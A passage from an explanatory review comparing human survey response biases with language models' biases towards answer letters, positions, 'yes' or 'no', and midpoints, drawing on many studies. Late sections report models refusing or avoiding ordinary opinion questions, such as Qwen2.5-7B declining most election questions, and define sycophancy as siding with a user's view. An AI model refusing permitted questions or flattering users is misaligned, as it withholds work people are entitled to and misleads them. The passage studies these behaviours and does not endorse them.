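| Vicuna-33B | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 | −14.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | −4.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | +0.5 |
| Falcon-40B | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 | +1.6 |
| Falcon-40B-instruct | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | +30.8 |

The differences for LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B-instruct are more than ten times the telephone survey average, and in opposite directions. The comparison is rough because the models answered exam questions with four options, while the survey respondents answered opinion questions with two. A survey also averages over hundreds of people, whose preferences can cancel out, whereas each row of the table describes one model. Some people may therefore lean as heavily as LLaMA-30B without the survey average showing it.

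Some of these models favour a middle option over the first or last. Falcon-40B was nearly as accurate with the correct answer at A as at D, but about 17 points more accurate with it at C than at D. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured C. On 1,000 questions with correct answers spread evenly across the letters, it chose C 32.3 percent of the time and D 19.6 percent.

A model's preference can also change with further training or a different prompt. Falcon-40B favours C, but Falcon-40B-instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, favours D. LLaMA-30B was biased against C when Zheng and colleagues asked it questions without examples, but towards C when they put five worked examples before each question. However, each model's bias was broadly consistent across subjects.

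Newer studies still find leanings in both directions. In the test on Ukrainian legal questions, Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured A, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured D over A. These leanings are probably stronger than in an ordinary test, because the question text was hidden and the models had little else to base their answers on. Results also differ among studies that give models survey questions. Didenko and colleagues cite one by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that found a bias towards "A" in 43 models, and another by Rupprecht and colleagues that found recency bias. They conclude that the size of option bias is well established but its direction is still disputed.

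Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, measured how much such a leaning could lower the accuracy of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. When they put the correct answers only in positions the model rarely chose, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0 to 53.3 percent. An option's position relative to the others also mattered. When they moved the wrong option most similar to the correct answer away from it, the model chose that wrong option less often, down from 42.2 to 33.4 percent (apparently as a share of its wrong answers), but its overall accuracy hardly changed.

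Models also favour certain answer positions when they write questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. The patterns were similar within each family, whereas Zheng and colleagues had found no consistent pattern within families when models answered questions. Deciding where to put a known answer is a different task from choosing among given options, so a model's preference in one may be a poor predictor of its preference in the other.

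### What happens without the letters

Zheng and colleagues attributed most of the bias to the letters, partly because GPT-3.5-turbo's unevenness nearly vanished when they were removed. The unevenness also became marginal in LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-7B. Falcon-7B-instruct, however, still had a large bias without the letters. Didenko and colleagues report that the standard deviation of its accuracy across the options fell from 28.7 to 13.7 points.

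Three larger models, LLaMA-30B, Vicuna-33B and Falcon-40B, also kept a pronounced bias. In two Llama 2 models, the bias grew slightly on two of the three tests. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models' letter bias and position bias had been offsetting each other, so removing the letters made the position bias more apparent. The switch to scoring the open models on each option's full text may also have affected the results.

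Using other familiar labels did not reliably reduce the bias. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with plain capital letters, 3.8 with digits, 6.8 with small letters and 8.1 with capitals in brackets. Brackets add no information about the answer, so a difference of that size between "A" and "(A)" is hard to explain except by the model's response to particular tokens.

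Jeong and colleagues later ran a similar test on Claude 3 Haiku, with and without letters and with the options in fixed or random order. They measured how far the model's choices were from an even spread, where 0 means perfectly even:

| Condition | Distance from even | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, fixed order | 0.0191 | 67.6% |
| No letters, fixed order | 0.0101 | 67.1% |
| Letters, random order | 0.0033 | 64.6% |
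| No letters, random order | 0.0018 | 23.8% |

Removing the letters roughly halved the unevenness, as in the 2023 results. The other two rows are harder to interpret. Shuffling alone made the choices much more even, and an uneven answer key is a more likely explanation than a letter bias, because shuffling balances the key. A letter bias can't explain the change, since a model that always answered "A" would keep doing so after shuffling. With both changes, the score fell to 23.8 percent, roughly what random guessing would achieve. A fault in matching the replies to the answer key seems a more plausible cause than Jeong and colleagues' explanation, that the model can't solve the problems without its shortcuts, because each change alone lowered the score by no more than three points. Random-looking answers would also be spread evenly, so the low unevenness in that row isn't evidence of an unbiased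 model.

Position alone can matter a great deal. The first version of Jev changed many of its answers when the options were reordered, even though each option kept its label. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* tested models that write questions and found that they put the correct answer first more often when they listed the four options without letters. Removing the letters usually had the opposite effect in the work of Zheng and colleagues. In the question-writing models, the letters seem to have suppressed a preference for putting the correct answer first.

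The experiments suggest that many models favour certain option letters and some favour certain positions, and that the relative strength of these biases depends on the model and the task. They don't show that removing the letters generally leaves only a small bias.

### What might cause the preference inside a model

One proposed cause is the frequency of labels in the training text. If C were the correct answer more often than other letters in the exam papers a model learned from, the model might come to favour C. But Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA models of four sizes, trained on the same data, did not favour the same letters, so frequency alone can't determine which letter a model favours. This evidence comes only from comparing existing models. Testing the cause directly would require training copies of one model on texts that differ in how often each letter is correct. Zheng and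 colleagues speculate that the mix and order of the training data interact with model size and other settings.

Another proposal starts from attention, the operation by which a model draws on other tokens when it processes each one. In the models that Zheng and colleagues tested, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the model processes option A without access to B, C and D, but can compare D with all the other options. This could favour A, which can influence the processing of every later option, or D, which has the most context and is closest to the point where the model answers. All 20 models had this one-way attention but favoured different letters, so it can't determine the direction of the bias by itself either. To test its contribution, researchers would need to change which options can draw on which and check whether the bias shifts.

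Researchers have also looked for the parts of the network that produce the bias. Attention heads, the parallel units that each select which earlier tokens to draw on, are natural candidates. Jeong and colleagues cite Choi and colleagues, who removed internal nodes that they held responsible for the bias, and Li and Gao, who analysed and reduced a fixed preference in the GPT-2 models, which OpenAI released in 2019. If removing a part weakens the bias, that part was contributing to it. However, the result applies to the model that the researchers altered, and since preferences vary between models, there is reason not to expect the same part to be responsible in all of them.

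*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* reports that a small classifier predicted better than chance where a model writing a multiple-choice question would put the correct answer. The classifier was trained on the model's internal state while the model was writing the question, before it had written any options. This result is a correlation and doesn't show that the model used the information to place the answer, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

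The researchers then took 200 questions for which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had put the correct answer at A, and calculated the average difference between its internal states before "B" answers and before "A" answers. Adding that difference near the end of the question, at the most effective layer of the network, moved just over 22 percent of the correct answers to B. The internal state therefore has some influence on where the model puts the correct answer, but the experiment doesn't show how the model acquired its preference for A.

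### Does the distinction between seen and heard options apply to models?

Didenko and colleagues state that the human account doesn't transfer directly to models that process text, but they don't test this. One difficulty is that the account could predict either primacy or recency. A prompt resembles a printed card because the whole list remains available until the model answers, which would suggest primacy. It also resembles speech because the model can't use later options when it processes earlier ones, which would suggest recency.

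Under either prediction, all text models would favour the same end of the list, but they don't. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B-instruct received the same kind of written list and favoured opposite ends. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for the third of four options fits neither prediction. The memory account of long spoken lists doesn't explain that preference either, because it predicts that both ends are favoured over the middle.

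The mechanisms also differ. Primacy in people depends on readers giving later options little or no thought. Under the first-token readout, the model processes every option before it answers. Only a model that reasons in writing could stop early, for example by arguing for A and never discussing the rest. Recency in people depends on each new option interrupting their thoughts about the previous one, and on memory that fades within seconds. Nothing interrupts a model between options, and the full text remains available to it when it answers.

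The human theory also doesn't cover letter labels. Candidates' names on a ballot don't come with an A or a B, and neither do the two options in a question such as "trustworthy or dangerous", so experiments that change their order measure position bias. But much of the bias in models disappears when the labels are removed. A model's overall preference for "A" therefore shouldn't be called primacy until someone has separated the effect of the letter from the effect of its position.

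In the telephone experiments, people's preference for the last option weakened when they could begin forming an answer before they heard the options. A modified version of this test might still be useful for models with backward-looking attention, which can process each option in light of the question only if the question comes first. The test would compare prompts that put the question before the list with prompts that put it after. A change in position bias between the two would show that the order of question and options affects models too, though not that the reason is the same as in people.

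## Do people and models agree too readily or retreat to "don't know"?

An option's wording can make it more likely to be chosen, as can its position in a list. Many people tend to agree with a survey statement regardless of its content. Language models often lean towards "yes" or "no", but which one varies by model. People and models also sometimes choose options that take no side, such as "don't know" or the midpoint of a scale.

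### How researchers detect acquiescence

Someone who agrees with a statement may believe it, or may simply tend to agree with things. Researchers separate the two by also asking about the reverse statement, often in a randomly chosen half of the sample. Suppose 60 percent of one half agree that "The city's buses are reliable", and 55 percent of the other half agree that "The city's buses are not reliable". If everyone answered from their opinion of the buses, the two figures would add up to about 100. Let $y_1$ be the share who agree with the statement and $y_2$ the share who agree with its reverse. The agreement index is

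$$A = y_1 + y_2 - 1$$

In this example the index is 0.60 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points of excess agreement. The index would be 1 if everyone agreed with both statements and −1 if everyone rejected both. If the tendency to agree raised both figures equally, each is 7.5 points too high, and 52.5 percent of people actually consider the buses reliable. We can't tell from these two figures alone whether it did. The calculation also needs a rule for "not sure" answers, which researchers sometimes count as half an agreement.

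Another method compares an agree/disagree question with a forced-choice question, which lists the competing views. Between 1974 and 1976, University of Michigan researchers ran three experiments on whether men are better suited to politics than women. According to HuffPost, 44.3 to 45.5 percent agreed that men were, but 32.5 to 38.3 percent chose that view from a list. Acquiescence may not explain the whole difference, because the list also included the view that men and women are equally suited. In an earlier version, 62.6 percent chose that answer, and some of those respondents may not have thought of it until they saw it.

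Questionnaires that measure a trait with many statements can use a balanced scale, where agreeing indicates the trait on half the statements and disagreeing indicates it on the other half (the reverse-keyed items). For example, a person who answers 4 out of 5 to every statement averages 4 on an unbalanced scale. On a balanced scale, the researcher scores the 4s on the reverse-keyed items as 2s, so the average is 3. Balancing removes the inflated score, but a 3 may not describe that person's attitude either.

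*Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* notes that scholars frequently use agree/disagree scales to measure populism, conspiracism, racism and sexism. An unbalanced scale can create false relationships between traits and groups. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) recount in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* that Campbell and colleagues warned in 1960 that less educated people might appear more authoritarian partly because they agreed more often.

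### How strongly people acquiesce, and why

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that Krosnick's 1999 review estimated acquiescence bias at around 10 percent. Recent estimates vary with the quality of the sample. Hill and Roberts (2023) showed online respondents either a claim from the 2016 US election campaign, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or the same claim negated with "did not". Cruz and colleagues reanalysed one of these surveys and found an average agreement index of 14.7 points.

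Hill and Roberts originally reported that the least educated respondents acquiesced most, as satisficing theory predicts. But the survey company had recorded the education level of 14 people as −3105, which distorted the estimate. Hill and Roberts (2025) published a correction. Without those 14 people, respondents who reported a postgraduate degree seemed to acquiesce most, which contradicted decades of survey research.

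To find out why, Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people on the original platform and 3,036 on a higher-quality panel. The index was 11.7 points on the original platform and 4.9 on the higher-quality panel. Postgraduates again appeared to acquiesce most on the original platform, but education made no difference on the higher-quality panel. Cruz and colleagues concluded that inattentive and fraudulent respondents had produced the pattern, since people who lie about having a postgraduate degree probably also answer other questions carelessly. The pattern was weaker but persisted among people who passed every attention check.

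The difference between the panels suggests that low effort causes much of the larger effect. But satisficing theory also predicts that less educated people acquiesce more, and the better panel showed no difference by education.

People may also agree out of deference, assuming that whoever wrote the statement knows the facts. Cruz and colleagues tested whether well-informed people defer when they remember an event but not its details. They added recent, widely known stories, including the false rumour that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. If forgotten details were the cause, highly educated people should have acquiesced less on the fresh stories. On the original platform, people claiming postgraduate degrees still answered the two versions of the Springfield question almost 25 points apart. On the better panel, answers to the two versions did not differ significantly at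 any level of education. Acquiescence also did not correlate with political knowledge.

Politeness towards an interviewer can't explain these results, because the surveys were online, though it may add to acquiescence in face-to-face and telephone interviews. The experiments don't explain why careful respondents on the better panel still agreed somewhat too often.

### The first comparison with language models

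In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024, first posted in 2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on 2,578 pairs of questions made from American opinion surveys. Some pairs tested for one of five biases known in people: acquiescence, order effects, the effect of adding "don't know", the effect of adding a midpoint, and different reactions to "forbid" and "not allow". The other pairs differed only in typing errors or scrambled letters, which earlier research had found had little effect on people. Each model answered every version 50 times.

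To test for acquiescence, Tjuatja and colleagues turned 176 two-option questions into yes/no questions that suggested the first option. For example, a question about whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak was changed to begin "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now". Six of the nine models moved significantly towards the suggested answer, one moved away from it, and two showed no reliable change. Solar, a modified Llama 2 model, moved 18.5 points towards it, while Llama 2 13B moved 11.9 points away.

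The typing errors make it harder to call this acquiescence. The leading question raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's choice of the suggested answer by 5.5 points, but scrambling the letters inside words, which suggests no answer, lowered its choice of the same option by 28.7 points. A model that reacts so strongly to misspelling may have moved 5.5 points just because the text changed. Llama 2 70B, its chat version and Solar did resemble people on this test. All three chose the suggested answer more often, and none of the three kinds of error changed their answers significantly.

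No model matched people on all five biases. People who are less sure of their opinions are more easily influenced by wording, but Tjuatja and colleagues did not consistently find this in the models. They compared the models with trends from earlier research and did not give people the same altered questions, so they could compare only the direction of effects, not their size.

### Braun's lean towards "no"

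Braun objected to the phrase "wouldn't you agree" because it presses for agreement and a "yes" or "no" in reply can be ambiguous. Braun tested five newer models on 37,975 versions of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. One set asked whether a contract clause was valid or void. Others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

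Braun concluded that the models leaned towards "no" in English, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish. The English conclusion depends on a questionable comparison between the number of "no" answers and the number of times each model had chosen the second option in the neutral question. This comparison works for "Do you agree?", where "no" corresponds to the second option, but not for "Do you disagree?", where "no" corresponds to the first option, which every model had chosen more often than the second.

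The agreement index avoids this problem because "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" are opposites. The table shows it for Braun's 3,394 English questions, calculated from the published counts:

| Model | First option in neutral question | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 67.1% | 59.0% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.7% | 41.7% | 78.4% | +0.20 |
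| Gemma 2 27B | 87.9% | 75.3% | 52.7% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1% | 38.0% | 92.1% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7% | 41.8% | 56.5% | −0.02 |

Four of the models said "yes" too often across the two opposite questions, and GPT-4o had almost no lean, so the counts don't support a general lean towards "no". They also don't establish acquiescence, because a model that has trouble with the word "disagree" could contradict itself too.

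All five models accepted the first option less often under every yes/no wording than under the neutral one. The neutral question named that option first, so a preference for whichever option comes first may have inflated its share. The results also support Braun's objection to leading questions. "Don't you agree?" produced more "yes" answers than "Do you agree?" in every model, by about 4 to 8 points, so part of the shift that Tjuatja and colleagues found may come from the phrase they used.

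### Leanings in current models

A larger set of models shows strong leanings in both directions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, published in July 2026, gave 29 models short logic questions. One stated that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it was true that Savir would probably be there. The study measured bias as a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. If every answer is "yes" or "no", this equals the agreement index, because a model that always says "yes" gets every "yes" question right and every "no" question wrong.

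The results ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B. Qwen3 4B scored −0.57, so models from the same family can lean in opposite directions. Larger models had milder leanings, such as −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A lean may not show in overall accuracy. Qwen3 0.6B got 54.8 percent of all questions right, but only 9.5 percent of those whose correct answer was "no". Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50 percent on both kinds of question. The study switched off written reasoning where possible, so these results are for quick answers.

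The way a researcher reverses a question can change whether a model appears to lean toward "yes" or "no". Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 23.5 percent of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 84.5 percent when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid", even though the correct answers were the same. "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, as "wouldn't you agree" does. An index based on only one form of negation may therefore measure how a model handles that form.

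A model may also favour "yes" because of the word itself, its place before or after "no" in the prompt, or a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026) separated these causes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1.35 million answers to moral dilemmas from ten recent models. Huang asked the models whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, and varied whether "yes" or "no" came first. Other versions replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, so that a model could affirm the question without saying "yes".

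With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an index of −0.91 when "yes" came first, meaning it nearly always answered "no", both when asked whether it approved of something and when asked whether it opposed it. Huang attributed −0.70 of this to the words and −0.21 to their order. When A and B replaced "yes" and "no", the model had no detectable preference for affirming or denying, so it was avoiding the word "yes" rather than rejecting what the question proposed.

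GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. With reasoning set to none, its yes/no index was only −0.08, which would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions. With neutral labels, its preference for affirming was +0.42, and this persisted when Huang replaced A and B with other labels. This result is the closest to human acquiescence because the preference is for affirming the proposal rather than for the word "yes". An ordinary yes/no question can hide this preference because an aversion to the word "yes" can offset it.

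Reasoning reduced some of these biases. It moved Sonnet 4.5's index 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest effort tested. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of position, but the preference for a word remained.

Some of these leanings are much larger than the 5 to 15 points found in the recent surveys of people. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked about political claims, while the models answered logic questions or moral dilemmas.

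### Looking good and pleasing the user

Acquiescence can resemble social desirability bias, a tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Reverse-keyed items, such as "I stay calm under pressure" and "I am easily stressed", can separate the two biases. An acquiescent respondent agrees with both statements, while one who wants to look good agrees with the first and rejects the second. But someone who really is calm gives the same answers as someone who wants to look calm, so these items can't distinguish them.

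Salecha and colleagues (2024) reported social desirability bias in models taking surveys of the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and neuroticism (cited in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). They varied how many questions a model saw at once, which affected how easily it could recognise a personality test. With more questions, scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait. Reversing the questions reduced this effect but did not eliminate it, so acquiescence can't be the whole explanation.

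Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of who is asking. Sycophancy is a tendency to side with a particular user's view, so a sycophantic model changes its answer when the user takes the other side. Sycophancy benchmarks test for this by giving the model a user's view. Huang makes the same distinction. The prompts about moral dilemmas expressed no user opinion, so Luna's preference for affirming isn't evidence of sycophancy.

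### Why people choose "don't know"

Many survey researchers have favoured a "no opinion" option because it allows people without an opinion to say so. Satisficing theory suggests that people who do have an opinion may also choose this option, to avoid the effort of working out their answer. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) examined both possibilities in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments in three household surveys.

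The "don't know" option was most attractive to people with the least education, to those who put little effort into answering, and on questions late in a survey. People also chose it more when they answered secretly than when they answered aloud. Satisficing theory predicts more shortcuts under most of these conditions. Leaving the option out did not make the opinions people gave less consistent over time, or less responsive to a deliberate change in the question. Consistency and responsiveness should both have fallen if omitting the option had forced many people to invent opinions. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering the option can prevent researchers from recording real opinions.

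But a "don't know" isn't always a shortcut. In the survey by Hill and Roberts, about 45 percent of answers from people with a high school education or less were "not sure", compared with 32 percent from those reporting postgraduate degrees. People with less education may have made less effort, but they may also have known less about the events. When Cruz and colleagues randomly assigned whether people could answer "not sure", removing the option did not increase acquiescence. On the better panel, the wording of the claim affected answers most when "not sure" was available.

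A midpoint raises a similar problem, because it can express a moderate opinion or no opinion. When a scale has a midpoint but no "don't know", people without an opinion may choose the midpoint. If the researcher adds "don't know", some of them choose that instead. This is called opinion floating, and it means the share of people at the midpoint partly depends on the other options offered.

### "Don't know" and midpoints in models

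Tjuatja and colleagues tested opinion floating by adding "don't know" to 126 questions that already had a midpoint. Five of the nine models then chose the midpoint significantly less often, as people do, though only by 1.6 to 4.3 points. But GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 11.9 points more often, and the other three models showed no reliable change.

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested the effect of removing the "don't know" option. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and collected 167,400 answers across the original and altered versions. Removing the option had little effect on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Phi-3.5-mini. Answers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B moved slightly towards the middle of the scale, but no model consistently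 showed this shift, which is known as opinion floating.

Adding a midpoint had clearer effects. It moved the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-7B closer to the centre on every type of scale, while smaller models were inconsistent. On 11-point scales, every model except the smallest chose the midpoint significantly more often than any other option. Rupprecht and colleagues also found that models chose it more often than they would if they spread their answers evenly. That is weak evidence of bias, because there is no reason to expect real opinions to be evenly spread. The change between scales with and without a midpoint is stronger evidence that the available options affect the result.

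All nine models also favoured the last option on the scale, and Llama 3.1 8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. A shift towards the centre could therefore be partly a position effect if the altered scale also changes which options come last. Testing each scale in both directions, with and without a midpoint, would separate the effect of the midpoint from the effect of order.

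Models can also avoid a question without choosing "don't know". Tjuatja and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 out of their main comparison because it gave a valid answer only about 21 times in 50, and often began with phrases such as "As a language model". GPT-3.5 gave about 48 valid answers in 50. The difference probably reflects how OpenAI trained GPT-4 to handle opinion questions rather than a lack of knowledge or effort.

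Rupprecht and colleagues found similar avoidance of particular subjects. On questions about elections, Qwen2.5-7B failed to give an answer on the scale 91.3 percent of the time, even with the original wording. Any average opinion calculated for Qwen on those questions would therefore use fewer than one in ten of its replies. They suggest that restrictions on sensitive content may be responsible. Their non-response figure combines "don't know" with replies in the wrong format, so it doesn't show how often a model deliberately declined to answer.

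They also added a sentence to the prompt saying that the question was very important to their research and that the model had better not refuse. This had no effect or slightly reduced refusals among the larger models, but Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B refused more often on most topics. The increase suggests that these two models were reacting to the pressure in the sentence, whereas an appeal to importance might motivate a person to try harder.

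An answer such as "don't know" also means different things in different tests. In an opinion survey, it leaves the researcher with no opinion to record. But in some tests of social bias, "unknown" is the correct answer, so a model that habitually chooses it can score well.

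## When does the option list outweigh the content, and is that satisficing?

The option list tends to decide a language model's answer when the content gives it little reason to prefer one option. The three conditions in satisficing theory are difficulty, ability and motivation. Difficulty and ability predict how often reordering the options changes a model's answer. The nearest substitute for motivation is how much a model reasons in writing before it answers, and results on the effect of that reasoning conflict.

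### Difficulty

Of the three conditions that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, difficulty had the most support in research on people. This fits the findings that the recency effect was stronger when spoken options were full sentences, and that ballot order had no detectable effect where party labels guide voters. The 1984 survey about children's qualities fits less well, because the order effect nearly disappeared when respondents used the same long card a second time.

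These examples mix hard wording, missing information and options that are about equally attractive. Research on models has concentrated on how close the options are, and a simple equation shows why closeness should matter. Suppose a model chooses between options labelled A and B. Let $c$ be the content term, which measures how strongly the model favours the option that starts at A because of its content. Let $p$ be the position term, which measures the pull of the first place and the letter A together. The log-odds of answering "A" are the natural logarithm of the probability of "A" divided by the probability of "B":

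$$\text{original order: } \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = p + c \qquad \text{options swapped: } \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = p - c$$

Positive log-odds favour "A", negative log-odds favour "B", and 0 means an even chance. When the options swap, the position term $p$ keeps its sign and the content term $c$ reverses. The model picks the same content both times if $c$ is larger in absolute value, and the same position both times if $p$ is larger. In the second case, its answer is position-determined.

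If the position term is 0.6 and the content term is 2, the log-odds of "A" are 2.6 in the original order and −1.4 after the swap, so the probability of "A" falls from 93 to 20 percent. The model chooses the same option both times, with slightly less confidence after the swap. If the content term is only 0.3, the log-odds are 0.9 and 0.3, and the probability of "A" is 71 percent and then 57 percent. The model now answers "A" both times, so it chooses a different option after the swap. The position term is the same in both cases, but it changes the choice only when the content term is small.

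The letter-prior formula of Zheng and colleagues has the same structure, because multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. A researcher can also use the equation to separate the two terms, since half the sum of the two log-odds gives $p$ and half their difference gives $c$.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) used an equation of this kind in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* to study how models choose between investments. They described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and asked for a one-letter answer. They then swapped the portfolios and asked again. Seven open models each saw 180 pairs where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, 180 where one had both a higher return and a higher risk, and 180 where the two were about equally attractive to the model.

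| | One plainly better | Trade-off | Near indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-determined choices | 0% | 14.0% | 42.0% |
| Lowest rate for any model | 0% | 4.4% | 26.7% |
| Highest rate for any model | 0% | 20.0% | 58.9% |
| Average size of content term (log-odds) | 6.1 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was plainly better. When choosing between the portfolios involved a trade-off, the order of the list determined the model's choice in 14 percent of comparisons. This result contradicts Buchanan and Foster's claim in their main text that models show the bias only when the two portfolios are identical, and that the bias therefore has no economic consequence.

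The rise from 14 to 42 percent comes partly from the design. Buchanan and Foster built the near-indifferent pairs from portfolios of about equal value on a scale implied by the models' own choices, which keeps the content term small. The difference between 0 and 14 percent is better evidence, because the returns and risks alone show which pairs contain a plainly better portfolio.

The equation fits any two answers if $p$ and $c$ can take new values for every question. It makes a prediction only if $p$ stays roughly constant, and in some models it doesn't. The position term of Qwen3 8B, a small Alibaba model, averaged +0.30 on the main sample of 680 pairs, favouring the first place, but −0.99 on randomly drawn pairs, favouring the last. Four of the other models, including both Llama models, each had similar averages on the two samples.

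Exam questions also show a link between close options and order effects. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of a model's top two options in the original order. They compared questions that flipped, meaning that reordering changed the content the model chose, with questions that stayed stable. In a typical test, a randomly chosen flipping question had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one about 85 percent of the time. The figure was still 76 percent among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the link. This is a correlation, and Ok and colleagues leave open whether the model's uncertainty causes the flips.

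This result differs from that of Tjuatja and colleagues, who found that 2023-generation models were not consistently more sensitive to changes in wording when their answers were less certain. Order effects may depend on uncertainty more than wording effects do, but the two studies also used different models and questions.

Translating a question can make it harder without changing its content. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight models MMLU exam questions in five languages, with the correct answers placed in each of the four positions in turn. They told each model to think step by step and measured its placement range, which is its highest accuracy across the four positions minus its lowest. For every model, the range averaged across Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish was larger than the range in English. GPT-5.2 had a range of 3.6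 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

Difficulty is probably not the only cause. GPT-5.2's range, the difference between its highest and lowest scores, was only 6.0 points in both Arabic and Japanese, while Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 points in Arabic but 2.6 in Chinese. Such isolated large ranges suggest that something specific to a model and a language is involved. The tests in the other languages also used about a tenth as many questions, which makes the range larger by chance.

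### Ability

Research on people supports ability less strongly than difficulty as a predictor, perhaps because researchers often measure ability by education. Less educated people varied their ratings less and chose "don't know" more often, but education made no difference to acquiescence on Cruz and colleagues' better panel. Knowledge is no more reliable a predictor, since Freeder and colleagues did not find a significantly larger ballot-order effect in elections that attract less-informed voters.

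The relationship is much stronger in models, where researchers can measure ability directly as accuracy. Ok and colleagues compared flip rates with accuracy for 41 models on up to 12 tests each. The rank correlation was −0.95, where −1 would mean higher accuracy always came with a lower flip rate.

Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a very accurate model can't change its answers often. But on four-option tests this limit applies only above 75 percent accuracy, and the correlation at or below that level was still −0.88. It was −0.89 when Ok and colleagues compared models' flip rates on one test with their accuracy on five others. Accuracy correlated much more weakly with positional skew, at −0.33. More capable models change their answers less often, but the answers they do change may still lean strongly towards one letter.

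These correlations don't separate ability from difficulty, since low accuracy can mean a weak model or a hard test. Ok and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing questions that were about equally hard for other models and that the model itself had answered equally well in the original order. Within these groups, the gap between the leading options still identified the question whose answer flipped when the options were reordered about 75 percent of the time. How close the options are for a particular model therefore matters beyond the question's general difficulty.

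A model's size is a less reliable guide to its position bias than its accuracy is. Li and colleagues concluded that larger models have much less position bias, but in their English tests most of the drop is between the smallest model and the others. Averaged over four ways of prompting, the placement range was 20.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It was 5.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter version, 6.6 for the 235-billion-parameter version, and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

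For some of the strongest models, reordering the options changes answers about as often as repeating the same prompt does. Ok and colleagues compared the two in three closed GPT models, which gave one-letter answers to MMLU questions. For GPT-6.1-Sol, repeating the prompt changed 1.7 percent of answers and reordering changed 1.6 percent. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the figures were 6.2 and 6.7 percent. Only GPT-6-Luna changed reliably more answers after reordering, 21.0 percent compared with 16.8 percent. They detected no bias towards a particular letter in any of the three.

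*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports a similar result for the law school admission test. Eight reasoning models answered 1,037 five-option questions with the options in their original order and again with the options shuffled. Shuffling changed whether the answer was correct on 0.5 to 6.2 percent of questions for the six stronger models, and on 25 to 30 percent for the two small models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Gains and losses nearly balanced in every model (GPT-5 lost three correct answers and gained two). Ku took this as evidence that the small models were answering inconsistently rather than favouring a position.

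The balance alone doesn't support that conclusion, because with correct answers spread evenly over the letters, a model that always answered "A" would also gain about as many correct answers from shuffling as it lost. Ku's other results are more convincing. No model's letter choices differed significantly from an even spread. When Ku asked the models each question five times without shuffling, the 7-billion-parameter model gave five identical answers on only 35 percent of questions, compared with 93 percent for GPT-5. Much of the small models' inconsistency would therefore have appeared without shuffling.

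The stronger models may also have seen these questions in training, which could make their answers more stable. But shuffling had little effect on a 77-question test that LSAC, which runs the exam, released after the models' training data ended. For each of the six models, it changed whether the answer was correct on one to four questions.

### Motivation and effort

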